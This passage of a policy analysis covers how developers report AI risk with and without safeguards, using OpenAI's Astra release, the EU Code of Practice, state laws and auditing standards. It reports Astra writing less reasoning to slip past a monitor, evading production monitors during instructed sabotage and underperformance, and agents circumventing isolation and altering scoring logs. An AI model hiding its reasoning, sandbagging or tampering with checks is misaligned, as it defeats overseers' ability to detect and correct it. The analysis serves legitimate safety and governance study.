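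OpenAI's most useful commitment for readers is to document why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning no longer apply. For a model that depends on its filters, those conditions might include a published jailbreak or the theft of the weights. Listing them would show which safeguards the net judgement depends on, even if the company gave no gross estimate. However, the commitment is to document this justification, not to publish it.

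The framework is weakest on manipulation. OpenAI says its approach there is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. If so, there may be no useful figure for gross risk at release, and any judgement of net risk would have to rely on what the company later finds in its own traffic.

### Astra and the missing Critical standard

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt further development of a model with Critical capabilities until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no such model at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one.

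OpenAI appears to have released Astra before publishing the new version of its framework. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the warning about Astra, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released the model two days later. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November.

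OpenAI did change its practices in the meantime. It paused some frontier training for two weeks, held back larger runs for longer, and stopped internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements. On 28 September it said it was working on a framework for safety cases in training. By 18 November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

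It is hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The two-week pause was not a complete halt, and smaller-scale work on frontier models continued afterwards under stricter controls. But the rule lets development continue once the company has specified suitable standards, and OpenAI may have done this internally. The 2025 document gives examples of adequate safeguards only for High capability, so readers have no published standard for checking whether Astra's safeguards were good enough for a Critical model.

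A strict reading of the rule would also have had a drawback, because OpenAI needed to work with Astra to learn how to contain it. Even so, the public had to take largely on trust the most important judgement about net risk that OpenAI had yet made under its framework.

### What the Astra report shows about biology

Astra's system card changes over time, so the date of the version matters. Six days after release, for example, OpenAI expanded the card's alignment section to explain that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

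The evidence on gross risk in biology is fairly detailed. Astra exceeded OpenAI's expert thresholds in three of the four tests for High capability after the company corrected for refusals. One of these tests required finding realistic errors in laboratory procedures that experts had written from their own experience. Astra scored 48.44% on it before any correction, above the threshold of 36.4%.

OpenAI used other tests to decide whether Astra had Critical biological capability. Because it trains its models to refuse much of this work, it also tested a helpful-only version.

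| Test for Critical capability | Released version of Astra | Helpful-only version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which coronaviruses enter which cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting how a virus and its bacterial host evolve (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Removing the refusals made little difference, so refusals probably weren't hiding much ability on these tests. In a fourth test, on packaging viruses used to deliver genes, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI concluded that the model was not Critical in biology and should keep the safeguards for High capability.

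This is an inability argument, and it depends on where the thresholds are set. OpenAI admits that setting them is difficult. For three of the tests it used internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change the methods and thresholds as it learns more. The tests are also indirect, because a model might be better or worse at designing a dangerous virus than at predicting the behaviour of existing ones. The results support the claim that Astra lacks Critical capability, but much less firmly than their two decimal places might suggest.

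SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra before its release. It received an ordinary version, a helpful-only version and two configurations with safeguards, which is almost exactly the combination that Bowen and colleagues recommend in the FAR.AI survey. SecureBio ran its capability tests with the production classifiers off. The helpful-only version reached 83% of published performance when reproducing biological AI models from scientific papers, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

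OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's capability results gives scores for the ordinary and helpful-only versions but none for the safeguarded configurations. It says the assessment covered refusals but not how often the safeguarded versions refused. Readers therefore can't tell from the summary how well the safeguards contained the capabilities it reports.

When correcting for refusals, SecureBio leaves refused questions out, whereas OpenAI counts them as correct. On OpenAI's run of the virology test, SecureBio's method would have given Astra about 60.2% instead of 63.11%. Both scores are far above the threshold, so the choice of method doesn't matter here, but it could decide the result for a model close to a threshold. Comparing corrected scores from organisations that use different methods could also give a false impression of progress.

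### What the report shows about cyber misuse

OpenAI had strong evidence that Astra's cyber capability was Critical. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The company suspected that some of these flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In tests by experts, it also took control of a computer through a well-protected browser.

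A note in OpenAI's announcement says that the published Astra results reflect the access that Daybreak Blue customers get. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue access removed filters but left the model's own refusals in place. If the same was true of Astra, the charted results may be closer to a test with filters off than to a helpful-only test, and any refusals would make them understate what the model can do. The Critical finding still holds because Astra crossed the threshold anyway, but an underestimate would matter to anyone estimating what a thief could do with the weights.

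OpenAI lists refusal training, classifiers, later detection of misuse, and stricter behaviour towards accounts it considers risky as safeguards. It also limits the most advanced cyber functions to selected users. Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% against cyber jailbreaks measures only the refusal training, as do the tests in the system card's jailbreak chapter.

One of those tests comes closer to measuring what determined attackers could do. An automated attacker holds a conversation with Astra, learns from its answers and tries again. If the attacker gets 100 attempts, for example, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. This standard is demanding because small chances of failure add up over many attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models even though the attackers were quite different from those used in training.

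An attacker can also reach Astra through somebody else's account by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%, so the share that succeeded fell by about 94%. This improvement is well measured, but it applies to a separate pathway and can't be counted as reducing the risk from malicious customers.

Theft is harder to assess because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions encrypting stored copies of Astra but doesn't estimate how likely theft is or how much the encryption reduces that likelihood. The company's announcement of the Critical finding also doesn't estimate how many severe incidents the safeguards might fail to prevent. Readers can see that OpenAI considered the net risk acceptable, but they can't calculate that risk from the published results.

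### What it shows about unauthorised actions

OpenAI's evidence suggests that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised actions, but better at hiding them. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which some monitors rely on.

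Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 tasks and a monitor misses 10% of cases. Undetected misbehaviour then occurs once in 100,000 tasks. If the model's successor misbehaves half as often but the monitor misses 30% of cases, the rate rises to 1.5 in 100,000, so the net risk is higher even though the model is better behaved. A report therefore needs to give the monitor's miss rate as well as the model's rate of misbehaviour. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's figures don't show that this happened with Astra.

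In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system and then checked whether monitors detected the attacks. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack when Astra hadn't been told about the monitor. When OpenAI told Astra about the monitor, without asking it to hide anything, the monitor caught substantially fewer. Astra wrote less reasoning, and in some attacks at the highest reasoning settings it wrote none. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

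OpenAI's production monitors look at both reasoning and actions, so the worst of these results doesn't apply to them directly. But Astra sometimes got past internal monitors when OpenAI asked it to sabotage a task. When it was told to do badly on a set of coding tasks without being noticed, the first layer of the production system caught it only 2.1% of the time.

AISI tested some of the abilities that could help Astra evade monitors, but not whether it does evade them. Astra followed instructions about what to include in its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could do mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. AISI ran out of time to complete its tests of longer tasks.

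OpenAI's 2025 framework already requires that, if a model with High or Critical capability can undermine its safeguards, the company's argument for those safeguards must hold up despite that ability. OpenAI's newer framework for regulators has a loss-of-control tier for models that match experts at long tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of detection. Astra's results don't clearly place it in that tier, because the fuller monitor caught all its attacks on the decoy. They do show that OpenAI can't assume a monitor's miss rate on an earlier model will hold for a new one without testing it again.

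| | Help with biological weapons | Cyber misuse | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gross result** | High capability, with scores corrected for refusals | Critical capability, with scores and working attacks | No uninstructed attacks on the decoy, though Astra can attack it when told to |
| **Safeguards counted** | Refusals and classifiers | Refusals, classifiers, detection and limited access | Alignment training and monitoring, plus isolation during development |
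| **Measured effect** | Jailbreak tests of refusals without the filters | 91.5% of jailbreaks refused without the filters | From all attacks on the decoy caught to almost no deliberate underperformance caught, depending on the test |
| **Important uncertainty** | Practical help in a real laboratory | Likelihood and consequences of theft | AISI's unfinished tests on long tasks |
| **Net judgement** | Keep the safeguards for High capability | Risk sufficiently minimised for release | Covered by the same release judgement |

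Gross risk is easiest to work out for cyber and biological capability. For unauthorised actions, the model's training is itself one of the main safeguards, so there is no single gross result. The measured effects don't add up to the net judgement in any of the three columns, because OpenAI reached that judgement by weighing the evidence as a whole.

### How Anthropic's reporting compares

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in the same month as Astra, makes the net judgement on weapons easier to find because it rates the remaining risk and names the safeguards behind the rating. OpenAI describes the risk as "sufficiently minimized", which means that it passed the company's test but doesn't show whether it passed easily.

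For cyber misuse, Anthropic's tests of Mythos without safeguards give a clear result for gross risk, and the outside attack on Fable's safeguards adds useful evidence about net risk. But the tests and the attack measure different things, and readers have to combine the results themselves.

Ratings of net risk can also reflect evidence that doesn't affect capability levels. For example, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" because of its doubts after the 2026 cyber incidents. OpenAI's High and Critical labels could not have shown that change, because a model's capability level should stay the same if the company only loses confidence in its safeguards. OpenAI would have to express the new doubt in its explanation of residual risk, where readers are more likely to miss it.

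### What developers withhold, and what outsiders can check

OpenAI says it may redact or summarise published results to protect safety or intellectual property. Safety is a strong reason to withhold working attack methods and detailed answers about weapons. It is a weaker reason to withhold overall figures, such as how many attacks a developer tried and how many succeeded. An attacker might use these figures to choose the weakest target, but readers need them to judge whether to count a safeguard as reducing risk. Intellectual property is a commercial reason, so readers can't judge whether an omission was justified unless the developer says which reason applies.

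OpenAI notes that much of the information relevant to nuclear weapons risk is classified, so it can't fully study that risk outside a classified setting. A developer may therefore need a government's help to assess the gross risk.

Outside assessors could fill part of the gap. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI uses them at its discretion, when it thinks a release calls for deeper testing and when suitable testers are available. On 16 November 2026 it went further and signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, these assessors can get access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. The first assessments focus on training and internal use, which tests of the public product don't cover.

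Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. It will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting controls, whether models do so under demanding tests, whether they have tried to during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. The first three questions concern the models' tendencies, while the last concerns a safeguard. Apollo could therefore provide evidence on both gross and net misalignment risk.

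Under their agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

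thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September, which was to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with access like that of employees. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord. The difference matters most for net risk. Outsiders can often measure a model's capabilities with access to the model alone, but to find out whether a monitor covered every training run or whether staff acted on its alerts, they need the company's internal records.

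## What do AI laws, codes and reporting standards require?

The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models comes closest to requiring developers to report both gross risk (without safeguards) and net risk (with them). Developers who sign it agree to compare a model's risk with safeguards to its risk when testers have brought out its full abilities. A regulator receives this comparison, but the public may see only a summary. California and New York require developers to publish their procedures and summarise their findings, but don't specify whether the findings should count safeguards. General standards on AI risk mostly cover net risk.

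### The comparison in the EU Code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks that come from these models' advanced abilities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, released by the European Commission on 10 July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out its safety and security commitments in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Under these commitments, developers always need to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation.

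A developer that signs the Code writes a Model Report for each model it puts on the EU market. Under Measure 7.3, the report estimates each systemic risk and compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk "with the model fully elicited". It also describes every safeguard and its limitations, explains how the developer ran its tests, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

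Measure 3.4 accepts estimates expressed as labels, such as "moderate" or "critical", as well as numbers. A developer could therefore report a critical risk for the fully elicited model and a moderate one with safeguards. A reader would learn that the safeguards greatly reduce the risk, but not how often they fail.

### Does "fully elicited" mean "without safeguards"?

The two phrases often describe the same test, but they are not equivalent. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* used the simpler one, asking developers to compare risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations". It also proposed a target of making this comparison for 100% of the systemic risks they identified. The European Commission published that draft on 19 December 2024 (*Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024) and a third on 11 March 2025 (*Third Draft of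 the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The final version uses the other phrase and has no numerical target, but the comparison still applies to the systemic risks in the report.

One difference is how hard the testers try. Suppose they measure the share of dangerous tasks that a model completes under four conditions:

| Invented test results | Plain requests | Full elicitation |
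|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | 4% | 30% |
| Safeguards off | 60% | 80% |

Against a capable attacker, the safeguards reduce the figure from 80% to 30%, or by 50 percentage points. A developer could compare 80% with 4% and claim a reduction of 76 points, but the extra 26 points come from testing the safeguards against people who barely tried to get past them. The second draft's wording made this mistake less likely because the two cases it compared differed only in their safeguards. The final Code guards against it in a separate appendix, which requires developers to test safeguards under attack.

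The final wording also leaves some doubt about whether testers have to remove the safeguards at all. The second draft's examples of elicitation included disabling safeguards and using helpful-only models. The final list omits both, though it includes more computing time, better tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. A developer might therefore attack the released model with good jailbreaks, treat it as "fully elicited" and report 30% instead of 80%.

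Other parts of the Code support the stricter reading. Elicitation has to at least match what the relevant attackers could do, and some of them could remove refusals. Testing teams should get the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough resources to find refusals that artificially lower a score. If a model refuses half the questions, its score doesn't reflect its full abilities, so 80% is the better figure to report. Readers can't be sure which figure they have unless the developer says which version it tested.

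Security creates a different problem, because elicitation can't show how likely theft would be without security measures. Suppose the theft of a model would lead to 100 harmful events, and security measures cut the chance of theft from 10% a year to 1%. Gross risk from theft is then ten expected events a year, and net risk is one. Elicitation helps to estimate the 100 events, but not the 10% chance of theft. The second draft covered this part of the comparison more clearly, because it also asked for the risk without security measures.

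The Code's final wording works better for misalignment. Its definition of elicitation covers a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, so testers can look for the conditions under which a model behaves worst, as AISI did with its simulated supply-chain attacks.

### Capability tiers and the safety margin

Measure 4.1 sets out how a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four main risks, the developer defines tiers based on a model's capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached.

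METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes an illustrative cyber tier. A model reaches it if, once elicited, it solves half of the attack problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer would then need to check the identity of customers who want the advanced cyber functions and have security good enough to stop most thieves. METR warns that the example framework may not reduce risks to acceptable levels.

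The Code's second draft suggested that a developer could justify release by showing that safeguards brought a model's risk "below the unacceptable risk tier", so a good filter could change the model's tier. The final Code requires developers to define tiers by capability, which a filter doesn't change, although tiers may also take risk estimates into account. OpenAI made a similar change when it replaced its pre- and post-safeguard risk levels with capability levels.

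The decision to proceed still depends on net risk. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer can add safeguards and assess it again. The Code doesn't set a numerical limit, so each developer writes and justifies its own criteria.

It does require a safety margin that must allow for safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". In the second draft, the margin covered weak elicitation, later improvements to the model and general uncertainty in the evidence, with no mention of failing safeguards. All three kinds of failure are realistic. OpenAI's agents circumvented their isolation in July 2026, Anthropic's biology filters were inactive on contractor chats, and OpenAI's agents tried to subvert a scoring program by changing its logs.

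The invented Systems A and B show how such a margin could work. Suppose each developer assumes that its filter misses twice as many attempts in use as in testing and is off for 1% of traffic. Net risk then rises from one harmful event a year to about 2.1 for A and about 12 for B. Almost all of the difference between A and B comes from the unfiltered traffic, so neither developer could calculate this margin without a gross figure.

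The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, but it calls for more thorough tests of a safeguard when the decision depends more heavily on it. Developers must also consider the chance that the safeguard will become less effective. A filter therefore needs much stronger evidence if it is the main reason for calling a weapons risk acceptable than if it adds protection to a model with little dangerous ability.

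### When the justification stops holding

Measure 7.2 requires a Model Report to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The second draft already called for listing such conditions, and OpenAI's framework for regulators contains a similar commitment.

The developer has to update the report if one of these conditions occurs, such as the publication of a universal jailbreak. Serious incidents, changes in how people use the model and better testing methods can also require an update. Developers update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed.

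A developer that deliberately changes a model must complete the update before releasing the change, but other updates are due only within "a reasonable amount of time". For a model as dangerous as System B, even a month could be far too long. The conditions would be more useful if the developer also stated how quickly it would restrict access after one occurred.

### Which versions of a model count

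In a risk assessment under the Code, "model" covers all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards, so they appear to count as two versions of one model. The Model Report must also describe how the versions on the market or in use differ in their safeguards and risks.

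This definition makes it harder to leave out a pathway. A report on Fable alone would cover the public product but omit vetted customers' use of Mythos. The Code also defines "use" to include the developer's own use, so a version available only to staff can contribute to the risk.

The Code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anybody can download. This exemption is based on marginal risk, since someone who stole the model would gain little that they couldn't already download. But a model can lose the commitment's protection without changing, if another developer releases the weights of a more capable model.

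After a model's release, Measure 3.5 requires developers to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, "such as the helpful-only model version, if it exists". Evaluators can then compare how the two versions perform. The words "if it exists" mean that a developer doesn't have to build a helpful-only version for them.

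These evaluators could also make gross results public. The Code protects them from retaliation only if they follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, for instance if publishing the findings would materially increase the risk. The developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, so the value of this access depends partly on whom it admits.

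A developer may avoid some of these duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed an assessment. The new model must score no more than slightly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must not know of any difference, including in safeguards, that would materially raise the risk. This saves repeated work, but the developer still needs to check that its filters work on the new model.

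### Who sees the report, and who has to write one?

Developers normally give the EU's AI Office the full Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and they can't redact anything unless national security law requires it. If the office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can deliver the report up to 15 business days late.

During that time the office receives an interim version, which has to include the reasons for considering the risk acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It doesn't have to include the comparison in Measure 7.3. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the regulator sees how much its net risk depends on safeguards.

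The public is entitled to much less information. Developers have to publish a summary only if, and as far as, doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary gives a "high-level" description of the results and safeguards, and developers may remove sensitive commercial information or details that would weaken the safeguards. A summary could meet this standard without giving a gross figure.

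These rules apply to relatively few companies. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would be subject to the obligations on systemic risk. They also warn that the Act's threshold, which is based on the computing used in training, could soon cover hundreds of models unless the Commission changes it.

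Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show compliance with the Act by other means, and gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Commission's enforcement powers. A developer that hasn't signed must still assess and reduce systemic risks, though it might try to do so without the comparison in Measure 7.3. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

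### Article 9 of the AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than to general-purpose models as such. It requires providers to identify foreseeable risks, take measures against them, and make sure that the remaining risk, called "residual risk", is acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

Suppose a recruitment tool working alone would wrongly reject 200 qualified applicants a year, and human reviewers catch 180 of these errors. Gross risk is 200 wrongful rejections a year and net risk is 20. The provider has to judge whether 20 is acceptable. It will probably need some idea of the gross risk to choose its safeguards, but Article 9 doesn't require it to publish a comparison of gross and net risk.

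Article 9 also ranks safeguards in order of preference. Providers should first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. They should then control the risks they can't remove, and give the organisations using the system the information and training they need. Correcting the recruitment tool so that it made only 20 errors would usually be more dependable than relying on busy reviewers to catch 180, even though net risk would be the same.

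Relying on residual risk makes more sense for the recruitment tool than for a general-purpose model, because the tool has a stated purpose and its provider can specify how people should use it. Article 9 also requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which might include an employer skipping the human review. A general-purpose model has many more uses and users, and its developer may offer several versions with different safeguards, so a single residual figure can leave out more.

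### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires developers to disclose their process. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, apply safeguards, and check before release that the safeguards are adequate. METR's example framework quotes the law's requirement that a developer's framework describe how the developer "approaches" these tasks.

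The law also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new model, but it does not specify whether the results should be reported with or without safeguards counted. One developer could report that its model can help a novice build a biological weapon without safeguards, while another could report that the same risk is low with its safeguards in place. Both would appear to comply if they had followed their own frameworks, but a reader couldn't compare their results.

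SB 53's definitions leave unclear whether developers should assess risk with or without safeguards. A developer's framework has to cover thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which suggests testing a model without its safeguards. But the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of how a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a model, and those activities normally involve safeguards.

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could well violate this rule by calling a risk low while knowing that the filter needed to keep it low was broken. It is much less clear that a developer with a working filter would mislead anyone by leaving out the figure for risk without safeguards.

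New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have limited net risk directly, because it applied to the danger of the model as released. Amendments removed the ban and made the law similar to California's SB 53. It now requires a published framework and summaries of risk assessments but, like SB 53, does not require a separate figure for risk before safeguards.

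Legislators could reasonably leave the form of these results open, because testing methods change quickly and a law that required one particular measure could soon be out of date. They could still require developers to state which safeguards each result counts, without prescribing any test. Readers would then know whether a finding of "low" risk described the model's abilities or the effect of its filters.

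### Reports on internal use

California goes further than the EU Code by requiring regular reports on models that a developer uses but hasn't released. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Their frameworks must also explain how they manage this risk, including the risk that a model will get around the systems meant to oversee it. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders may never see them.

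METR's example framework reflects this difference. The August 2025 version drew on the EU Code and had no separate section on internal-use reports. METR added one in the November version, when it also took SB 53 into account. The November version also calls for testing a model at several points before release, such as before more teams get access to it, before it receives new tools, and before it runs important internal operations.

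The EU Code covers internal use in principle. Developers agree to continue using a model only if its risks are acceptable, and to run lighter tests during its development. But the full assessment and the Model Report are required mainly when a developer puts a model on the market. The stricter second draft required an assessment before a developer deployed a model "internally or externally". Under the final version, a developer that lets only its own staff use a powerful model might not have to send the AI Office a Model Report.

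Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues wrote their guide to internal-use reporting with the EU Code and both state laws in mind. They suggest a common format and consider two main dangers: an AI system acting against its developer's wishes, and a person inside the company misusing it. For each, they examine means, motive and opportunity.

Reporting means, motive and opportunity separately helps to distinguish gross from net risk. A model's means are its abilities, and its motive is its tendency to misbehave. Its opportunity depends largely on safeguards such as isolation, monitoring and limits on access. If a company reported only that its internal risk was low, the office receiving the report couldn't tell whether the model was weak, well behaved or well contained. A report with all three parts would show what might change if containment failed.

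### NIST and ISO standards

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to document net risk. The 2023 framework is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI system. It also advises organisations to show that a system's remaining risk is within their risk tolerance, which they set themselves.

Its wording is not entirely consistent. It defines residual risk in one place as "risk remaining after risk treatment", which matches the usual meaning of net risk, but elsewhere calls it "the sum of all unmitigated risks". "Unmitigated" could mean that a risk remains despite the safeguards, that no safeguard applies to it, or that the analyst is ignoring safeguards.

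The choice makes a large difference for the version of System B with an unguarded pathway:

| Possible meaning of "unmitigated" | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|
| Risk that remains despite the safeguards | 50.95 |
| Risk on pathways with no safeguard | 50 |
| Risk with all safeguards ignored | 1,000 |

The first meaning fits best because the context is the risk that remains for customers and users. An organisation that follows the framework should still state its own definition, since "unmitigated risk" often means gross risk elsewhere.

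NIST's draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, deals more directly with advanced models. It advises developers to measure what a model could help malicious people do and to test whether those people could get past its safeguards. It also recommends a margin between the estimated risk at release and the highest level the developer would accept. Following this advice would produce most of the evidence needed to report risk with and without safeguards, but the guidance is voluntary and doesn't require developers to publish the two figures side by side.

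ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, also focuses on residual risk. It requires management to approve the plan for treating risks and to accept the risks that remain. Independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard, but the certificate shows only that it has a suitable management system, not that any particular model has a low gross or net risk.

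ISO/IEC 23894 gives more detailed guidance on AI risk and builds on ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management. Under ISO 31000, analysts consider how effective existing controls are when they first analyse a risk, so their starting figure may already be partly net of controls. For example, a developer that has always used a filter could count the filter's effect in its first estimate, then report only the further reduction from a new monitor. Anyone who read that first estimate as gross risk would underestimate what could happen if both the filter and the monitor failed.

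### The STREAM reporting standard

STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers how to report individual tests rather than overall risk. Its first version applies to benchmarks for dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Under STREAM, developers should explain what a test measures, how they scored it, how people performed on it, and how the result affected their decisions. They should also state which model version they tested, which safeguards were active, and any methods they used to bypass those safeguards.

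This information would answer many of the questions that gross results raise. Readers of a STREAM report should be able to see whether a model tested "without guardrails" still refused requests, and whether a low score might be due to weak elicitation. But reporting a figure for net risk isn't part of the standard, so a developer could follow STREAM perfectly without estimating how often its safeguards fail in public use.

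### The requirements compared

A developer could combine several of these instruments. STREAM would make the developer's capability tests easier to interpret, and the EU Code would add the comparison with safeguards, the safety margin and the conditions under which the judgement no longer holds. The table lists each instrument's requirements in December 2026.

| Instrument | Gross results | Net results | Evidence about safeguards | Audience | Force |
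|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Risk with the model fully elicited | Risk with safeguards, and why it is acceptable | Tests under attack, limitations and a safety margin | AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Foreseeable risks, but no separate gross figure | Residual risk for each hazard and overall | Testing and records of the measures taken | Mainly the provider and the authorities | Binding once the duties for high-risk systems apply |
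| California's SB 53 | Not specified | Not specified | How the developer applies and reviews safeguards | Public, with internal-use summaries for the state | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not specified | Not specified | Similar to California | Public and the state | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No separate figure | Documented residual risk | Regular safety evaluations | Buyers and users | Voluntary |
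| NIST AI 800-1 | Measures of possible misuse | Estimated risk at release | Attempts to get past safeguards | Mainly the developer, with some public reporting | Voluntary draft |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | No separate figure | Residual risk accepted by management | Treatment plans and records | Management and, for 42001, auditors | Voluntary |
| STREAM | Capability scores and how testers obtained them | None | Safeguards active in the test and ways around them | Readers of model reports | Voluntary proposal |

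## When do auditing, accounting and process safety allow a net figure?

Auditors, accountants and safety engineers also subtract safeguards from risks, under written rules about when they may do so. An auditor has to test a company's controls before relying on them. An accountant may subtract a debt from a claim only if the right to do so would survive a bankruptcy. An engineer counts a protective device only if it is effective, independent of other devices and can be checked. They may not count a safeguard that fails these tests, even if it is useful in practice.

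### Auditors give no credit for untested controls

An auditor checks whether a company's accounts contain a material misstatement, which is an error or fraud large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts. The international standard for assessing this risk is ISA 315 (Revised 2019). Under the UK edition, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 315 (Revised July 2020)* (2025), auditors split the risk into inherent risk and control risk. Inherent risk, which corresponds to gross risk, is how prone an item in the accounts is to material misstatement before the auditor considers any related controls. Control risk, which corresponds to a miss rate, is the chance that the company's controls won't prevent the misstatement, or catch and correct it in time.

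Auditors could once assess inherent risk and control risk together, but they now have to assess them separately, according to the *ISA 315 (Revised 2019) First-Time Implementation Guide* (2022) from the IAASB, the international board that sets auditing standards. A combined rating has the same weakness as the net figures for Systems A and B, since "low" could describe a simple item or a complicated one with strong controls. The IAASB also wanted auditors to be more consistent about which risks they call significant. A risk now counts as significant if its inherent risk is close to the top of the range, or if another standard requires auditors to treat it as significant, as with fraud. A company therefore can't remove the label by adding a control, just as OpenAI can't lower a model's capability level by adding a filter.

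If the auditor doesn't plan to test whether the controls work, the combined risk has to equal the inherent risk. The IAASB guide describes control risk in this case as "maximum". The controls may still work, but the auditor doesn't count them without evidence.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's revenue figure would be materially misstated without controls, and expects the controls to miss 20% of such misstatements. If the auditor tests the controls and they perform as expected, the auditor assesses the risk of a material misstatement at 10%. If the auditor doesn't plan to test them, the assessed risk stays at 50%, and the auditor has to check more transactions directly. To keep the chance of approving misstated accounts at 2%, those checks could miss 20% of misstatements in the first case but only 4% in the second. Auditors usually express these judgements in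 words rather than percentages, but the reasoning is the same.

Under *ISA 330*, the companion standard on responding to risks, auditors have to test not only that a control exists but also how it operated at the relevant times, how consistently, and who or what carried it out. Asking the staff is not enough. Auditors also consider whether the control depends on other controls. For example, software that checks every invoice is reliable only if the company limits who can change it. If the tests show that a control didn't work as expected, the auditor has to revise the risk assessment.

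Test results also expire. India's version of the rule, which TaxGuru reproduces, lets auditors use evidence from earlier years, but they must test each control they rely on at least once in every third audit. They must test it in the current audit if there has been a relevant change or if the control covers a significant risk.

### Accountants need an offset that survives insolvency

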